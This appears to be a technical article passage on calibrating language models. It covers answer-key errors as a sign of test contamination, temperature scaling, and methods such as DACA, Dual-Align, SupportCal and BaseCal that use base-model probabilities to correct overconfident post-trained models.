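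Errors in the answer key offer another way to detect memorisation. When the keyed answer is plainly wrong, a model that has not memorised the test should choose the true answer. A model that gives 95% probability to the wrong keyed option was probably trained on the test. Because the benchmark scores that option as correct, a contaminated model can look well calibrated on questions where an uncontaminated model looks overconfident.

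## Using base-model probabilities to correct post-trained models

Post-training often makes a model more useful but worse calibrated, as it did with GPT-4. The usual way to correct this requires questions with known answers, which are expensive to collect in fields such as medicine. Since 2025, several research groups have instead used the base model's probabilities as the reference. These methods assume that the base model is calibrated, so their results also indirectly test that assumption.

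### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the score z of every answer letter by the same number τ, the temperature, before the model converts the scores into probabilities:

q<sub>i</sub>(τ) = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/τ).

This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and normalising again. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence. Here is the effect of τ = 2.5 on a four-option question when the other three options share the remaining probability equally:

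| Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89% |
| 97% | 68% |
| 60% | 38% |

Changing the temperature doesn't change how the options rank by probability, so accuracy stays the same. When the answers are known, the evaluator picks the temperature that gives the lowest log loss.

Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of 2.5 to largely correct the calibration of Anthropic's early chat model on three different evaluations. They had trained the chat model from their base models by reinforcement learning. If the training had only raised every base probability to the power 2.5 and normalised, this temperature would recover the base model's probabilities exactly. The real change was surely messier, but much of the base model's calibration seems to have survived despite the inflated confidence. They warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in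 ways that no temperature can correct.

### Matching the base model where the two agree

Luo and colleagues proposed a way to find the temperature without known answers, called Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA):

1. Give the same questions to the base model and its post-trained version, and read the normalised letter probabilities of both.
2. Discard every question on which their top answers differ.
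3. On the remaining questions, find the τ that minimises the average of Σ p<sub>i</sub> log(p<sub>i</sub>/q<sub>i</sub>(τ)), where p is the base model's probability and q the post-trained model's.
4. Use that τ for the post-trained model from then on. The base model is no longer needed.

The quantity in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Minimising it gives the same τ as fitting to an answer key randomly sampled from the base model's probabilities. The method therefore treats those probabilities as the true probabilities of each answer being correct.

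Without step 2, disagreements would make the post-trained model underconfident. Suppose the base model is calibrated and gets 60% of questions right, while the post-trained model gets 70% right. If the post-trained model used the base model's confidence on every question, its average confidence would be 60%, 10 points below its accuracy.

Fitting the post-trained model's temperature to the base model's probabilities can make this worse. Suppose the base model gives 70% to A and 10% to each other option, while the post-trained model gives 95% to B and splits the rest evenly. At any finite temperature, B gets more than 25%, but the base model gives it only 10%. The closest match is at infinite temperature, where every option gets 25%. Questions like this raise the temperature fitted to the whole test.

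The main results, as top-answer ECE, include these. MedMCQA is a set of questions from medical entrance exams:

| Post-trained model | Benchmark | Uncorrected | DACA | Temperature fitted to known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat | MedMCQA | 26.6% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | MedMCQA | 19.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | MedMCQA | 21.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
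| Gemma 3 12B Instruct | MMLU | 23.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | MMLU | 17.8% | 9.5% | 8.3% |

DACA does about as well as a temperature fitted to known answers. On DeepSeek, though, confidence in DACA's worst bin was still off by 33.5 points, against 11.5 with known answers. Its Brier score was 0.229, and a calibrated model that gives every answer the same confidence would score no worse than 0.25, so the corrected confidences can't do much to separate right answers from wrong ones.

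The MMLU figures are averages over 57 subjects, each with its own temperature. The average subject has about 250 test questions, and even a perfectly calibrated model would typically get an ECE of about 6% on that many, so most of the 8% or 9% ECE that remains after correction could be noise.

### Using the disagreements

Discarding questions on which the base and post-trained models disagree can waste a lot of data. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the two versions disagreed on a median of 28.9% of questions in MedMCQA and 46.7% in MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. Two methods from 2026 try to use these questions.

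Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared base and post-trained models layer by layer. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and researchers can convert its state after any layer into provisional probabilities for the answer letters. When the two models agreed on the answer, these probabilities stayed similar through the layers, and the post-trained model's excess confidence appeared in the final output. When they disagreed, the probabilities diverged sharply at an intermediate layer.

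Their method, Dual-Align, therefore relies less on the base model's final probabilities when the split is large. Instead, it measures how evenly the chosen answer's score is spread over the layers after the split, and picks a temperature that brings this spread closer to the base model's. On MMLU, it lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 10.8% to 2.9%, compared with 7.8% for DACA and 1.5% with known answers. Matching only the final probabilities, without separating out the disagreements, lowered it only to 10.3%.

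Dual-Align assumes more about base models than DACA does. It also assumes that the way a base model's answer builds up over the layers indicates how likely the answer is to be right. The paper's proof assumes this too, so only the experiments support it.

*SupportCal* makes a smaller change. It still matches the post-trained model to its own base model and counts agreements in full, but it gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is the product of two factors. The first is the base model's probability for the post-trained model's choice, divided by its probability for its top answer. If the base model gives A 45% and B 40%, and the post-trained model chooses B, this factor is 0.89. If the base model gives A 90% and B 5%, it is 0.06. The second factor is the same ratio averaged over other base models of similar size.

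| Average ECE | Uncorrected | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, 12 models | 31.9% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| MathQA, 7 models | 26.4% | 7.8% | 5.7% |

The other base models provide weaker confirmation than their number suggests, because they were trained on much of the same web text and can share misconceptions. SupportCal also selects the group of models that most favours the post-trained model's answers.

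The paper also shows that the best temperature is finite if, averaged over all the questions, the post-trained model's scores have a higher mean when weighted by the base model's probabilities than when weighted equally. This corrects the DACA paper's claim that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than an equal share of the probability. That claim holds in the example above, but not if both models give C and D very low probabilities and differ only over A and B.

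### Beyond answer letters

*BaseCal* extends the idea to free-form answers. The post-trained model generates an answer, and the confidence score is the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens, given the question.

On MMLU, this gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ECEs of 3.8% to 4.7%, all lower than DACA's. On the open questions in TriviaQA, the ECEs ranged from 2.7% to 11.2%, but on those in Natural Questions and SQuAD, they were between 21% and 32%.

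These large errors don't show that base models are badly calibrated on open questions, because averaging token probabilities doesn't give the probability of the whole answer. If a base model gives "George" 40% and then "Washington" 98%, the average is 69%, but the probability of the full name is 39%. The good results on TriviaQA are equally indirect evidence of calibration.

A second version of BaseCal avoids running the base model for each new answer. It learns a linear map from the post-trained model's last internal state to the base model's, then applies the base model's output layer. Its average ECE over all the tests was 18.6%, compared with 16.4% for the version that runs the base model. Post-training evidently leaves enough information in the model to reconstruct much of what the base model would have predicted. This is consistent with Anthropic's success in correcting a post-trained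 model's calibration with a single temperature.

### Does a successful correction show that the base model is calibrated?

Luo and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.5% for the Llama 3 8B base model on MedMCQA. When they corrected three post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B on the same benchmark, the ECEs were about 7%. The corrected models were better calibrated than the base model, so the base model's calibration explains their results only to a limited extent.

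This is possible because the correction passes on only one number. A base model can be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others and still lead to a good temperature. The choice of reference also mattered surprisingly little when they corrected two large chat models with unrelated base models:

| Base model used as reference | Its own ECE on MedMCQA | GPT-4o after correction | DeepSeek-V3 after correction |
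|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 21.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.0% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.4% | 7.0% | 6.7% |

A reference with less than half the ECE improved the result by a point at most. (The paper gives the same figure, 6.990 ± 0.102, for Qwen's own ECE and for DeepSeek-V3 corrected with Qwen, so one of them is probably a copying error.)

A base model that is calibrated on all questions can still be miscalibrated on the ones where it agrees with the post-trained model. Suppose a base model gives 70% to its top answer on each of 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. The post-trained model agrees with it on 800 of them, and 650 of those answers are right. The base model's 70% confidence is correct overall but about 11 points too low on the agreements, and DACA would copy this error.

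The uncorrected models were also so overconfident that almost any softening of their probabilities would have helped. A good control, which the baselines in these papers don't include, would apply a fixed temperature, such as Anthropic's 2.5, to every model. If that worked nearly as well as the base-model correction, the base model would be contributing little.

The results also depend heavily on the set-up. On MedMCQA, the Dual-Align paper reports that DACA left Gemma 3 27B with an ECE of 26.9%, while *SupportCal* reports 3.9% for the same method, model and benchmark. Müller and colleagues couldn't get any letter probabilities from the base version of this model, so a poorly suited prompt may partly explain the difference.

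The published ECEs of the base models themselves are therefore better evidence than the corrections.

### When the base model is wrong

Keeping only the questions on which the two models agree doesn't protect against errors they share. Suppose both models choose the same popular answer on 100 questions, and the base model assigns each answer a probability of 80%, but only 50 are right. DACA would set the post-trained model's confidence to about 80%, leaving it 30 points overconfident. A temperature fitted to known answers would lower that confidence to about 50%.

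TruthfulQA is a natural place to look for this problem because its questions target common misconceptions. Luo and colleagues used it as an open-ended test, in which the base and post-trained models both judged whether the post-trained model's answer was correct. DACA lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5 32B Instruct from 31.0% to 5.2%, but the log loss after correction was 0.698, slightly worse than the 0.693 obtained by assigning every answer a probability of 50%. All six corrected models did worse than this constant prediction on both log loss and Brier score. The correction removed much of the overconfidence, but the corrected probabilities weren't a useful guide to which answers were right. The experiment doesn't show whether misconceptions in the base models caused this.

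Without known answers, one can't tell which of two conflicting models is miscalibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth* illustrates this with forecasts of whether an investment will double in value. A strong model forecasts 10% in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, for an average of 40%, while a reference model always forecasts 50%. Because the averages differ, the models can't both be calibrated. If the reference is calibrated, changing the strong model's forecasts to 20% and 80% lowers its average squared error by at least 0.01. If the strong model is calibrated instead, the same change to the same forecasts raises the error by 0.01.

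The paper proves that such a correction still helps with an imperfect reference, as long as the gain is larger than a penalty that grows with the reference's calibration error. Estimating that error takes only a small set of questions with known answers. With 200 questions, chance moves the gap between average confidence and accuracy by only about 3 points, so a 30-point error in the base model would be obvious.
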